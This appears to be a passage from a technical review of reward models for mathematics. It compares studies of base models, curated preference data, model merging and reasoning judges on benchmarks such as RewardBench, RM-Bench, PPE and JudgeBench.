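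The two-feature example shows how a reward model can avoid the trade-off. Suppose it gets better at finding the bad step and lowers the wrong solution's mark for correctness from 0.6 to 0.1. With the weight still at 0.5, the wrong solution now scores 0.50 and the right one 0.55, so the model matches the mathematics label. The chat scores don't change. If accuracy in a controlled experiment rose on mathematics and stayed level on votes, that would therefore point to better checking, while a matching fall on votes would point to a change in weights.

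## Experiments that change the training data or the base model

To find out why one reward model is better at mathematics than another, researchers can train several that differ in only one respect. Most such experiments vary either the base model (the language model that a developer turns into a reward model) or the preference pairs used for training. If accuracy in mathematics depends mainly on the ability to find mistakes, the base model should affect that accuracy more than the preference pairs do.

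### Base models and preference pairs in RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues trained 120 scalar reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss. Most started from one of five language models with seven or eight billion parameters: Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and Tulu 3 at three stages of its training. The Allen Institute for AI built Tulu 3 on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also trained a few reward models with 70 billion parameters.

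The experiments used two collections of preference pairs, separately and together. The Tulu collection has 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork collection has 80,000 pairs selected from existing data sets. The table shows accuracy on four parts of RewardBench 2, averaged over the five smaller base models.

| Training pairs | Mathematics | Factuality | Focus | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
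| Tulu | 63.2% | 72.8% | 73.7% | 81.9% |
| Skywork | 63.0% | 61.9% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Both | 63.1% | 74.8% | 86.3% | 86.3% |

Switching from Tulu to Skywork pairs raised accuracy by 15 points on Focus and lowered it by 11 on Factuality. Average accuracy on mathematics barely changed, because gains of up to 7 points for some base models offset losses of up to 5.5 points for others.

The base model had a more consistent effect on mathematics:

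| Base model | Tulu pairs | Skywork pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 62.3% | 60.7% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9% | 66.7% | 61.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 64.5% | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| Tulu 3 70B SFT | 65.6% | not reported | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | not reported | not reported | 69.9% |

With both collections, the Qwen reward model outscored two models ten times its size. Its lead over the larger Llama model is only three of the 183 mathematics items, well within sampling error, but a model with seven billion parameters still kept up with one of 70 billion. Malik and colleagues note that Qwen's Instruct models are strong at mathematics, and they conclude that a reward model inherits abilities from its base model.

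Much of Qwen's advantage seems to come from pretraining, when a language model learns from large amounts of text before it is trained to follow instructions. Malik and colleagues also built reward models on the pretrained versions of Llama and Qwen, using both collections of pairs. The Llama version scored 61.2% in mathematics and the Qwen version 68.3%. Starting from Llama's Instruct version instead raised the average over all six parts of the benchmark by 7.9 points, but it raised the mathematics score by only one item. For Qwen, the same change added six items in mathematics.

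Malik and colleagues also trained reward models with five combinations of base model, data and learning rate for one, two and three epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the data. A second or third epoch did not improve the mathematics score for any combination, but a second epoch improved the Focus score for four of the five. For example, the Qwen reward model trained on the Tulu pairs scored 70.5% on mathematics after one epoch, 64.5% after two and 61.2% after three. Its Focus scores were 63.2%, 76.0% and 74.5%. (The column headings in this part of the appendix are out of order, but the two-epoch scores match those in the main table of trained models.)

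The previous table lists only the run with the best overall average for each combination. For Qwen on Tulu pairs, that was the two-epoch run, which scored 64.5% in mathematics. The one-epoch run scored 70.5%, only two items below the model trained on Skywork pairs. The apparent 7-point benefit of the Skywork data for Qwen is therefore mostly a result of how the researchers chose which run to report. The lower score after two epochs also suggests that longer training on general preference pairs can erode some of a base model's mathematical ability.

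Another explanation for Qwen's lead is that reward models slightly favour answers from their own base model's family. Malik and colleagues found this tendency when their reward models ranked eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Of the eight models that supplied answers for the mathematics part of RewardBench 2, three are from the Qwen family and two are from the Llama family. If the Qwen models wrote a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones, a Qwen-based reward model would gain points without finding any mistakes.

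JudgeBench offers a partial check, because GPT-4o wrote all of its answers. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested their Skywork-Reward-V2 models on its 56 mathematics pairs. The reward model built on Qwen3-0.6B got 46 right, and the one built on the larger Llama-3.2-1B got 41. Among the models with eight billion parameters, the Llama version got 50 right and the Qwen version 46. The small Qwen model therefore still leads when no Qwen model wrote the answers, but the larger one does not, and differences of four or five pairs are too small to be conclusive.

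### Language models specialised in mathematics

If mathematical accuracy comes from the base model, a language model trained specially for mathematics might be expected to judge solutions well. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, found the opposite. They did not train reward models at all. They gave a language model a question and one answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and told it to reply only "Yes" or "No". They then read off the probabilities that the model assigned to these two words and calculated

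$$p'_{\text{yes}} = \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}.$$

The answer with the higher value wins the comparison. In one example, a correct program for Fibonacci numbers got 0.67 and a faulty one got 0.35, so the comparison counts as a success.

The researchers used this method on RewardBench with four models specialised in mathematics: two sizes of Qwen-Math, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llemma-7B. All four did worse than general instruction-following models and a trained reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. Models specialised in programming had no such general weakness, and the best of them matched the reward model. Garg and colleagues suggest that mathematical training teaches a model to write out long chains of reasoning, which makes it less suited to a task that requires an immediate one-word answer.

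On this explanation, the specialised models may know enough mathematics to judge the solutions but fail to express their judgments in the required format. Results for GPT-4o-mini, a general model from OpenAI, show that the format can change how accurate a model appears on mathematics relative to chat. With the yes-or-no method, it chose correctly in 59.5% of the mathematics pairs and 83.7% of the chat pairs. When it saw both answers and picked one, it chose correctly in 73.4% of the mathematics pairs and 77.6% of the chat pairs.

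The test set is a more serious problem, because a model can succeed on RewardBench's mathematics pairs by recognizing the human-written solutions. Garg and colleagues also ran their general models on RM-Bench, where a single model wrote both solutions, and the scores changed completely:

| Model | RewardBench mathematics | RM-Bench mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 98.2% | 48.5% |
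| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 96.2% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 88.1% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 56.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 46.3% | 56.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 95.8% | 64.7% |

The general models with the highest scores on RewardBench were close to chance on RM-Bench, while the two Qwen models, which had looked weakest, did best. A one-billion-parameter language model is also unlikely to check competition mathematics better than a seven-billion-parameter model from a family known for its mathematics. RewardBench scores obtained with this method, including the specialised models' low scores, are therefore weak evidence of whether a model can find mistakes.

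The study is consistent with the results of Malik and colleagues, whose scalar reward models output a score directly instead of answering "Yes" or "No". A fairer test of specialised models would be to train them as scalar reward models and evaluate them on solutions from a single source.

### Merging a mathematics model into a reward model

Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, came closer to such a test by combining a specialised model with a finished reward model. They started from Llama 2 7B, an older model from Meta, and trained it as a general reward model on UltraFeedback, a collection of answers to 64,000 prompts with preference labels from GPT-4. Other developers had already trained the same Llama model to solve mathematics problems, which produced MetaMath-7B and MAmmoTH-7B. Because all of these models began with identical weights, each weight in one corresponds to a weight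 in the others, and the researchers could average them:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{maths}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{reward}}.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for a model's weights and $\lambda$ for the share taken from the mathematics model, which was 0.35 in the main experiments. If a weight is 0.8 in the mathematics model and 0.4 in the reward model, the combined weight is 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.4, or 0.54. The layer that outputs the score comes unchanged from the reward model, since the mathematics model has no such layer. The method needs no further training, only a small set of preference pairs about mathematics to choose $\lambda$.

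The table shows results on RewardBench. The last two rows are for a merger with a programming model and for the original reward model after further training on mathematics pairs from another benchmark, Auto-J Eval.

| Reward model | Mathematics | Code | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.2% | 78.9% | 95.8% | 47.6% | 44.6% |
| Merged with MetaMath | 79.6% | 85.7% | 95.8% | 44.5% | 43.5% |
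| Merged with MAmmoTH | 85.2% | 84.1% | 96.1% | 44.7% | 43.8% |
| Merged with a programming model | 71.8% | 84.3% | 96.1% | 45.6% | 43.9% |
| Trained further on mathematics pairs | 68.7% | 79.1% | 94.7% | 48.5% | 44.4% |

Merging in a mathematics model raised accuracy by 11 or 17 points on mathematics and by 5 to 7 points on code, and left chat almost unchanged. The programming model also improved accuracy on mathematics, but only a little. Some ability therefore seems to transfer in both directions between mathematics and programming.

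The chat score could hardly have risen, because the original model already ranked 95.8% of those pairs correctly. The Chat Hard score could have risen much more, but it fell by about 3 points, or 14 of its 456 pairs. Most Chat Hard pairs test whether a reward model can detect an answer to the wrong question, so the drop is not evidence of lower agreement with people's tastes. When the researchers merged MAmmoTH2-7B-Plus, a newer mathematics model, into a reward model built on Mistral 7B, the Chat Hard score rose, but the safety score fell and the code score fell by about a point. Lin and colleagues connect the safety losses to earlier work in which removing safety data from a reward model's training improved its reasoning. They do not explain the mixed results on Chat Hard.

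The Mistral merger also raised mathematics accuracy on RewardBench from 55.0% to 85.0%, but this gain calls for the same caution as the scores in *IPO*, since merging may have changed how the reward model responds to terse, human-written solutions. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by taking all the candidate solutions from the same model. They had Llama-2-7B-chat write 16 solutions to each GSM8K problem and used each reward model to pick one.

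| Reward model | RewardBench mathematics | Right answer picked from 16 on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original | 68.2% | 35.3% |
| Llama 2, merged with MetaMath | 79.6% | 40.7% |
| Llama 2, merged with MAmmoTH | 85.2% | 40.5% |
| Mistral, original | 55.0% | 44.2% |
| Mistral, merged with MAmmoTH2-Plus | 85.0% | 46.6% |

The original Mistral reward model picked right answers more often than any of the Llama 2 models, though it had the lowest RewardBench score of the five. Merging raised its RewardBench score by 30 points but its GSM8K score by only 2.4. The Llama 2 models gained a little over 5 points on GSM8K. Merging therefore appears to improve the choice between right and wrong solutions, but by less than the RewardBench figures suggest.

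Further training on Auto-J's mathematics pairs had almost no effect outside those pairs. The published percentages are consistent with a set of only 32 pairs, so this is weak evidence about mathematical preference data in general. In a set that small, the increase from 84.4% to 87.5% after merging with a mathematics model amounts to one more pair judged correctly.

DogeRM did not test transfer from mathematics to human preference, because the labels in Auto-J come from GPT-4. The merged models' scores on Auto-J pairs outside mathematics and code rose by at most half a percentage point, from 79.2% to 79.7%. IPO did not test this transfer either, because its comparisons relied on RewardBench and RM-Bench.

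### More and better preference pairs

The Skywork-Reward-V2 project shows that preference data can substantially improve accuracy on mathematics, even though the mathematics averages on RewardBench 2 were nearly constant. Liu, Zeng and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, gathering 40 million preference pairs from public collections and trying to find and correct the bad labels.

In the first of two stages, annotators checked a small set of pairs under detailed guidelines. They could use search engines and language models, but had to make the final judgment themselves. Language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts. The researchers trained a reward model on the result, looked for the kinds of pairs it got wrong, and collected more like them. They repeated this eight times and ended up with about a million pairs.

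In the second stage, reward models checked the remaining tens of millions of pairs. A pair could keep its existing label if the best reward model so far agreed with it. Otherwise, language models judged the pair again. Another reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, further checked consistency. This left 26 million pairs for training.

The researchers tested the effect of curation on an early version of the data with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought no improvement over the model trained on the small starting set, but the average score rose as they added curated data. A model trained on 1.8% of the curated mixture, about 290,000 pairs, had a higher average score than the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

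The next experiment compared ways of curating the first-round data. Filtering by language models alone raised the average by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. In a separate test of human annotation, the starting model averaged 71.0. Annotation raised this to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, to 72.1 when they also had notes on what a good answer should contain, and to 74.2 with the full procedure, which included search engines and other tools. Each method used a different sample of pairs, and before curation, models trained on the three samples differed by up to 0.6 points. The choice of sample could therefore explain the gain of 0.4, but the gain of 3.2 is too large for that.

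These averages don't show whether curation helped with correctness or with preference. The average for the 16-million-pair version covers six benchmarks, only one of which, PPE Human Preference, consists of human votes. Such an average could rise by 3.2 points with no change in the PPE Human Preference score if the other five scores each rose by 3.8 points.

The next table breaks down the scores of three finished reward models by type. All three have eight billion parameters and come from the Llama 3.1 family. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B is the project's first-generation model, trained on the 80,000-pair Skywork collection. The last model is an experimental version trained on the 26 million pairs plus pairs from the discarded 14 million whose chosen and rejected answers were swapped.

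| Training pairs | RewardBench 2 mathematics | PPE Correctness | PPE Human Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 62.8% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| 26 million | 77.6% | 83.4% | 77.3% |
| 26 million plus swapped pairs | 83.1% | 87.2% | 79.8% |

The mathematics score rose by 15 points, or 27 items, when the training data grew from 80,000 pairs to 26 million, a larger gain than any change of base model produced in the RewardBench 2 experiments. A Llama model that scores in the low sixties after training on an ordinary collection therefore still has mathematical ability that better data can bring out. Only 7.5% of the pairs are about mathematics, according to the categories assigned in the first stage, but that would still be nearly two million pairs. Other training details also changed between the two generations, so the data may not account for the whole gain.

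The comparison between models trained with and without the swapped pairs is cleaner, because the two models share a base model and most of their data. Adding the pairs improved accuracy by 5.5 points on mathematics, 3.8 on PPE Correctness and 2.5 on human votes. It removed about a quarter of the errors on both correctness tests and a ninth of those on the votes. The smaller reduction does not prove that the model improved less on preference, since nobody knows how accurately a perfect reward model could predict the votes. Both models got 50 of JudgeBench's 56 mathematics pairs right.

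Better labels may explain why both kinds of accuracy rose. Liu, Zeng and colleagues divided pairs into objective ones, where one answer is better for reasons that can be checked, and subjective ones. In their analysis, agreement was 75% on objective pairs and 63% on subjective ones when language models labelled the pairs alone. With their combined method, it rose to 93% and 84%, so curation improved the subjective labels at least as much as the objective ones.

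The researchers cite *WorldPM*, another 2025 study of large-scale preference data, which had a different finding. More data improved its accuracy on objective preferences but not on subjective ones. This only partly matches the failure of uncurated data in the researchers' own experiments, which showed up in an overall average. The rise on human votes in the table suggests that accuracy on subjective preferences can also improve if the labels are good.

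This conclusion assumes that the test votes did not leak into the training data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed every pair that shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with a benchmark prompt. They later searched prompts and answers for runs as short as five, used a language model to screen out common phrases, and reported no real overlap among the new matches. These checks make it much less likely that direct copying explains the high vote scores. However, reworded copies could still have passed, and the developers ran the checks themselves.

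### Whether better correctness brings better agreement with voters

Malik and colleagues also ran 17 of their reward models on both halves of PPE, which tests more directly whether correctness and human preference improve together. They trained the models in the next table for one epoch at the same learning rate. Where two scores appear, they trained two models with the same listed settings.

| Base model | Training pairs | PPE Correctness | PPE Human Preference |
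|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.8%, 58.8% | 63.5%, 63.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Both | 60.8% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 64.6%, 63.7% | 63.2%, 63.4% |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 59.5% | 61.0% |

Changing the base model from Tulu to Llama Instruct raised accuracy on correctness by about 4 points with Tulu pairs and by about 3 with both collections. Agreement with voters rose by less than half a point in both cases. Random errors in the vote labels would shrink any true gain, but probably not by this much. If 30% of the vote labels were wrong, a true gain of 4.4 points would appear as about 1.8 points, but the measured gain with Tulu pairs was 0.05.

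With the Tulu base model, replacing the Tulu preference pairs with Skywork pairs lowered agreement with voters by about 2.5 points. The correctness score did not clearly change, since it was between the scores of the two models trained on Tulu pairs. In this small set of models, the base model mainly affected correctness, and the preference pairs mainly affected agreement with voters.

However, PPE Correctness also covers tasks outside mathematics, and most of the gain came from those tasks. On the mathematics part of RewardBench 2, the Llama model trained on Tulu pairs scored 63.9% and the corresponding Tulu model 62.3%, a difference of three items. The comparison shows that a reward model can get better at recognizing correct answers without agreeing more with voters, but it doesn't establish this for mathematics alone.

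Malik and colleagues also reversed preferences in the Tulu data to see what bad labels would do. One resulting model matched only 36.2% of human votes and 40.0% of the correctness labels, while models trained with the same settings on the normal data matched 63.5% and 60%. Each pair of figures adds up to about 100%, as expected if the first model had learned to put the worse answer first. The training labels therefore still determine which answer gets the higher score, so ability inherited from the base model is not enough.

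Another model trained on reversed data scored 62.2% on the votes and 54.5% on correctness, compared with 62.5% and 59.2% for a model trained on normal data with the same settings. Damaged labels can evidently make a model worse at recognizing correct answers while barely changing its agreement with voters. One possible reason is that simple cues such as length help to predict votes and can still be learned from noisy data, while correctness depends on finer distinctions.

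The two PPE scores have a correlation of 0.93 across all 17 models, but only 0.63 without the three models trained on reversed labels. The second figure is more useful for judging whether a good reward model for mathematics is also good at predicting votes, since nobody would deploy a model trained on reversed labels.

The comparison leaves out Qwen, the base model that did best in mathematics. Malik and colleagues chose these 17 reward models for experiments in training a Tulu policy, and they used only models that split text into tokens the same way as Tulu. The nearest substitute is the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, where the smallest Qwen model was much better at mathematics than the smallest Llama model but slightly worse at predicting votes.

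## Experiments that let the reward model reason first

If finding mathematical mistakes takes computation, writing out its reasoning should improve a reward model's accuracy more on mathematics than on people's preferences. A fair test would compare two reward models with the same base model and training data, only one of which reasons before judging. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come close, but most of them test chat on parts of RewardBench or RM-Bench, which do not measure agreement with voters.

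### RM-R1

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained reasoning reward models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model reads a prompt and two answers, and is instructed to classify the prompt first. "Reasoning" prompts involve mathematics, programming or several steps of deduction, and "Chat" prompts cover open conversation, rewriting and safety. For a Reasoning prompt, the model solves the problem itself and checks both answers against its solution. For a Chat prompt, it writes a rubric of weighted criteria, explains why it chose them, and compares the answers on each. In both cases, it ends by choosing answer A or B.

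One example prompt was a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. RM-R1 wrote a rubric that weighted accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%, and its verdict matched the label. A version trained without the first stage left accuracy out of its rubric and chose the other answer.

That first stage is distillation, in which a model learns to imitate text from stronger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote judgments of about 8,700 pairs, and about a quarter of the judgments were wrong, mostly on harder chat prompts. For these pairs, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the correct verdict and asked it to write new reasoning that led to that verdict.

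The second stage is reinforcement learning on about 64,000 pairs. The model writes seven judgments of each pair. A judgment earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it does not, whatever the quality of the reasoning. The training algorithm, GRPO, then compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_7)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_7)}.$$

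If five of the seven verdicts are right, the mean reward is 0.43 and the standard deviation is 0.90. Each right judgment gets a value of 0.63 and each wrong one −1.58, so training makes right judgments more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all seven verdicts are right, or all seven are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the pair doesn't push training in either direction.

About two thirds of the training pairs are reasoning tasks. Many come from the 80,000-pair Skywork collection, but Chen and colleagues removed about 30% of it, mostly mathematics and code. Every rejected answer in the removed pairs contained a formatting marker that the chosen answers lacked, so a reward model could have learned to detect the marker instead of the mistake.

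The next table shows how each part of the method affected Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on RewardBench, whose Reasoning score combines mathematics and code.

| Version | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95.8% | 74.3% | 86.8% | 86.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 92.5% | 81.5% | 89.7% | 94.4% |
| With rubrics | 93.0% | 82.5% | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| With rubrics and prompt classification | 92.3% | 82.6% | 91.6% | 96.3% |
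| Full RM-R1, with distillation first | 95.3% | 83.1% | 91.9% | 95.2% |

The full method raised the score by 8.9 points on Reasoning and 8.8 on Chat Hard, so it also helped outside mathematics and code. It lowered the Chat score by 0.5 points, or about two of the 358 chat pairs. Classifying the prompts helped Reasoning and slightly hurt Chat, while distillation did the opposite.

This table does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the model in the first row was not trained on the preference pairs. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the same base model on the same pairs to give only a verdict. It averaged 90.9% on RewardBench, compared with 85.8% before training and 91.4% for RM-R1. Training on the pairs accounts for 5.1 of the 5.6 points gained, and reasoning for the other 0.5. Reasoning added 3.7 points on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB. Chen and colleagues report only overall scores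 for this comparison, so it does not show how much reasoning added in mathematics or in chat.

Another comparison does separate the two. Chen and colleagues trained some versions of RM-R1 from ordinary Qwen2.5 Instruct models and others from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, a series that had already learned to reason at length from 800,000 examples. The table shows RM-Bench accuracy for the Instruct version first, then the DeepSeek version.

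| Size | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 67.0% to 83.9% (+16.9) | 66.6% to 64.0% (−2.6) |
| 14B | 75.4% to 90.5% (+15.1) | 75.6% to 71.8% (−3.8) |
| 32B | 80.2% to 91.8% (+11.6) | 75.3% to 74.2% (−1.1) |

Earlier practice at reasoning raised accuracy on mathematics by 12 to 17 points, to well above 2024's best score of 71.4%. The losses in chat amount to five or fewer of the 129 items and could be chance. Since RM-Bench's chat items contain false statements, the models evidently got better at finding mathematical errors but not factual ones. This is probably because writing more lets a model redo a calculation but doesn't supply a fact it never learned.

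### Reward Reasoning Model

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) skips the imitation stage and trains DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models directly with reinforcement learning, using the same rewards of 1 and −1. The resulting models, RRM-7B and RRM-32B, are unrelated to the 2024 paper *RRM*. Instead of separate routes for chat and reasoning, they use one set of instructions for every subject, which lists general criteria such as accuracy, helpfulness and harmlessness.

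The researchers assembled about 420,000 preference pairs. In 180,000 of them, a rule-based checker marked the chosen answer correct and the rejected one incorrect. The training data for RRM-32B included these checked pairs, but the data for RRM-7B did not.

The study's close control, DirectJudge, uses the same base models and training data as RRM but outputs its verdict immediately. The table compares the two on RewardBench and on PandaLM Test, a set of pairs whose human preference labels reflect qualities such as clarity, formality and adherence to instructions.

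| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | PandaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectJudge-7B | 86.0% | 69.7% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 70.3% |
| RRM-7B | 87.7% | 70.4% | 80.7% | 90.0% | 72.9% |
| RRM-7B, 16 votes | 92.1% | 71.5% | 81.3% | 93.8% | 75.9% |
| DirectJudge-32B | 96.1% | 85.1% | 89.5% | 90.9% | 76.7% |
| RRM-32B | 94.7% | 81.1% | 90.7% | 98.3% | 78.8% |
| RRM-32B, 16 votes | 96.1% | 81.4% | 91.6% | 98.6% | 80.2% |

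With a single verdict, reasoning raised accuracy on mathematics and code by 10.5 points at 7B and 7.4 points at 32B. On Chat, it raised accuracy by 1.7 points at 7B but lowered it by 1.4 at 32B. On Chat Hard, the 32B model's accuracy fell by 4.0 points, or 18 of the 456 pairs. RRM-7B made its large gain on Reasoning without training on pairs labeled by a correctness checker, so those labels cannot explain that gain.

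One weakness of the control is that both base models had already learned to reason at length, so forcing them to answer at once may put them at a disadvantage, as Garg and colleagues suggested for language models specialised in mathematics. A judge can also recognize the human-written solutions in the RewardBench pairs by their style.

Tests in which one model wrote both solutions avoid the problem of style, but they do not include DirectJudge. On the MATH pairs in PPE, RRM-32B scored 94.3%, or 95.4% with a majority of five verdicts, well above Claude 3.5's 86% in 2024. It did less well on the mathematics part of RM-Bench, where *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists its score as 81.4%, about 10 points below the version of RM-R1 with the same base model. A model's accuracy therefore depends on its training method as well as its ability to reason.

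Two of the three ways RRM can use extra computation are writing more before its verdict and taking the majority of several verdicts on the same pair. Writing more raised overall RewardBench accuracy at all three model sizes tested. With 16 votes, RRM-7B gained 4.4 points on Chat and 3.8 on Reasoning, so voting helped ordinary conversation about as much as mathematics and code.

The third way is to make more comparisons when there are more than two answers. In a knockout tournament, the winner of each comparison goes on to the next round, so choosing among eight answers takes seven comparisons. In a full round robin, every answer is compared with every other, which takes 28 comparisons, and the researchers convert the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. On MATH problems with eight candidate solutions, RRM-32B picked a correct one 90.0% of the time with a knockout and 90.3%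 with Elo ratings. Sampling eight verdicts per comparison raised these figures to 90.4% and 90.5%. A full round robin with eight verdicts per comparison therefore improved accuracy by half a point over a knockout with one verdict per comparison, but took 224 verdicts instead of seven.

### The same model with thinking on and off

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, avoided differences in training altogether. Qwen3 language models have a "thinking" mode that users can turn on or off. The researchers ran three small ones on RewardBench in both modes and showed each pair in both orders. Here are the English results, with thinking off and then on:

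| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.0% to 83.0% (+19.1) | 44.5% to 46.6% (+2.1) | 47.8% to 48.1% (+0.3) | 51.5% to 70.3% (+18.8) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5% to 93.0% (+6.6) | 46.6% to 60.1% (+13.5) | 71.6% to 71.7% (+0.1) | 65.8% to 86.9% (+21.1) |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.1% to 96.1% (+1.0) | 60.1% to 78.8% (+18.7) | 84.2% to 87.7% (+3.5) | 77.1% to 96.1% (+19.0) |

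Thinking raised every score. The gain on easy chat shrank from 19 points to 1 as the models grew, but the largest model had fewer than 5 points left to gain there. The smallest model gained as much on easy chat as on Reasoning. The paper's text describes the gap as largest on Chat Hard, but in its figures the gain is larger on Reasoning than on Chat Hard at every model size.

In a separate multilingual test of Qwen3-4B, thinking lowered the average Chat score across 23 languages from 93.95% to 93.85% and raised the average Reasoning score by 20.3 points. Chat accuracy fell in 12 languages, rose in 10 and stayed the same in one, while Reasoning accuracy rose in all 23.

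Jayarao and colleagues also tried other ways of helping the models while thinking was turned off. They supplied a detailed rubric for each part of the benchmark in one test and a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet in another. The table shows how many points each kind of help added for Qwen3-4B.

| Help | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | −2.0 | +8.8 | +11.2 | +1.5 |
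| Reference answer | 0.0 | +10.3 | +5.8 | +8.6 |
| Thinking | +1.0 | +18.7 | +3.5 | +19.0 |

These results are some of the best evidence that hidden computation limits accuracy in mathematics. A rubric, which lists what to look for but leaves all the computation to the model, barely helped on Reasoning. A reference answer, which spares the model some of that computation, helped more, and thinking helped most. In safety, where the difficulty is mainly in knowing the rules, the rubric helped three times as much as thinking.

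Thinking took about 1.5 times as much computation as an immediate verdict on Chat and 2.5 times as much on Reasoning. Showing the model seven worked examples took seven to nine times as much and added only 2 points on Reasoning.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

The rewards in RM-R1 and *Reward Reasoning Model* do not measure the quality of the reasoning. In the sickle-cell example, RM-R1 chose the labelled winner, but one of its objections to the other answer was that vision loss is not a typical symptom, even though the disease can damage eyesight.

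Wang and colleagues measured how often a judge's reasons match those of people. They started with HelpSteer3, a collection of preference pairs whose human annotators explained their choices. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate reasons, and they kept pairs with three to seven of them. The judge listed five reasons before its verdict. Another language model then matched these one to one with the human reasons and scored each match between 0 and 1. The rationale consistency for a pair is the sum of these scores divided by the number of human reasons.

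In one pair, the user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The expert preferred the second answer and gave four reasons, including that the first answer omits the product's name and exceeds the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the second answer too. o3 counted the characters and gave three of the expert's four reasons, for a consistency of 75%. o3-mini praised the emoji and clear labels and gave none of the expert's reasons.

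Over the whole benchmark, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested had a consistency of only about 40%. Low consistency does not necessarily mean that a model's reasons were false, because a valid reason counts only if the annotator also mentioned it.

The researchers then trained Qwen3 reward models with two different rewards. The first depended only on the verdict. The second multiplied the reward for the verdict by the average precision of the reasons, so a wrong verdict received no reward even if the reasons were good. Average precision is higher when the model finds more of the human reasons and lists them earlier. For example, if there are four human reasons and the model's first and third reasons match two of them, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42.

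The table shows accuracy first with the verdict-only reward, then with the combined reward. All these tests have correctness labels, except for some of the safety pairs.

| Test | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 92.6% to 95.7% (+3.1) | 95.9% to 95.5% (−0.4) |
| RM-Bench, chat | 72.3% to 75.7% (+3.4) | 68.7% to 74.9% (+6.2) |
| RM-Bench, code | 77.8% to 82.2% (+4.4) | 81.3% to 84.4% (+3.1) |
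| RM-Bench, safety | 91.7% to 93.2% (+1.5) | 93.6% to 93.6% (0.0) |
| JudgeBench, mathematics | 78.6% to 91.1% (+12.5) | 82.1% to 82.1% (0.0) |

Rewarding good reasons helped both models on chat but only the smaller one on mathematics. The 12.5-point gain on JudgeBench amounts to seven of 56 pairs. On RM-Bench, the larger model was already so accurate in mathematics that it could gain at most 4 points. It had much more room to improve in chat, where it may have been relying on tone or length instead of identifying the false statement.

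The verdict-only reward also made the models' stated reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 25% to 21% under that reward and rose to 37% under the combined one. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% under the verdict-only reward and fell almost to zero under the combined one.

During training, however, models trained with the two rewards agreed with the human preference labels almost equally often. Better reasons improved most scores on the correctness tests without clearly improving agreement with people. This agreement was measured on the training pairs, so it is weaker evidence than a test on new votes.

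### Reasoning only when the first verdict is uncertain

Long reasoning is expensive, and many comparisons do not need it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, trained a single model to judge both ways. It first gives an immediate verdict, A or B, and reasons at length only if two measures of confidence are both low. The first is the gap between the probabilities of the two verdicts,

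$$C^I = |P(A) - P(B)|.$$

If the model gives A a probability of 0.52 and B 0.46, the gap is only 0.06. The second measure falls when the model gives more probability to words other than A and B. The threshold for each measure is its average over the training pairs that the model judged correctly. The rule does not depend on the subject, so an unclear chat comparison can trigger reasoning while an obvious mathematical mistake may not.

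These are the results for the version built on Qwen3-8B:

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always immediate | 87.5% | 80.3% | 65.1% |
| Always reasoning | 91.9% | 88.2% | 72.4% |
| Reasoning when uncertain | 92.0% | 87.9% | 73.0% |
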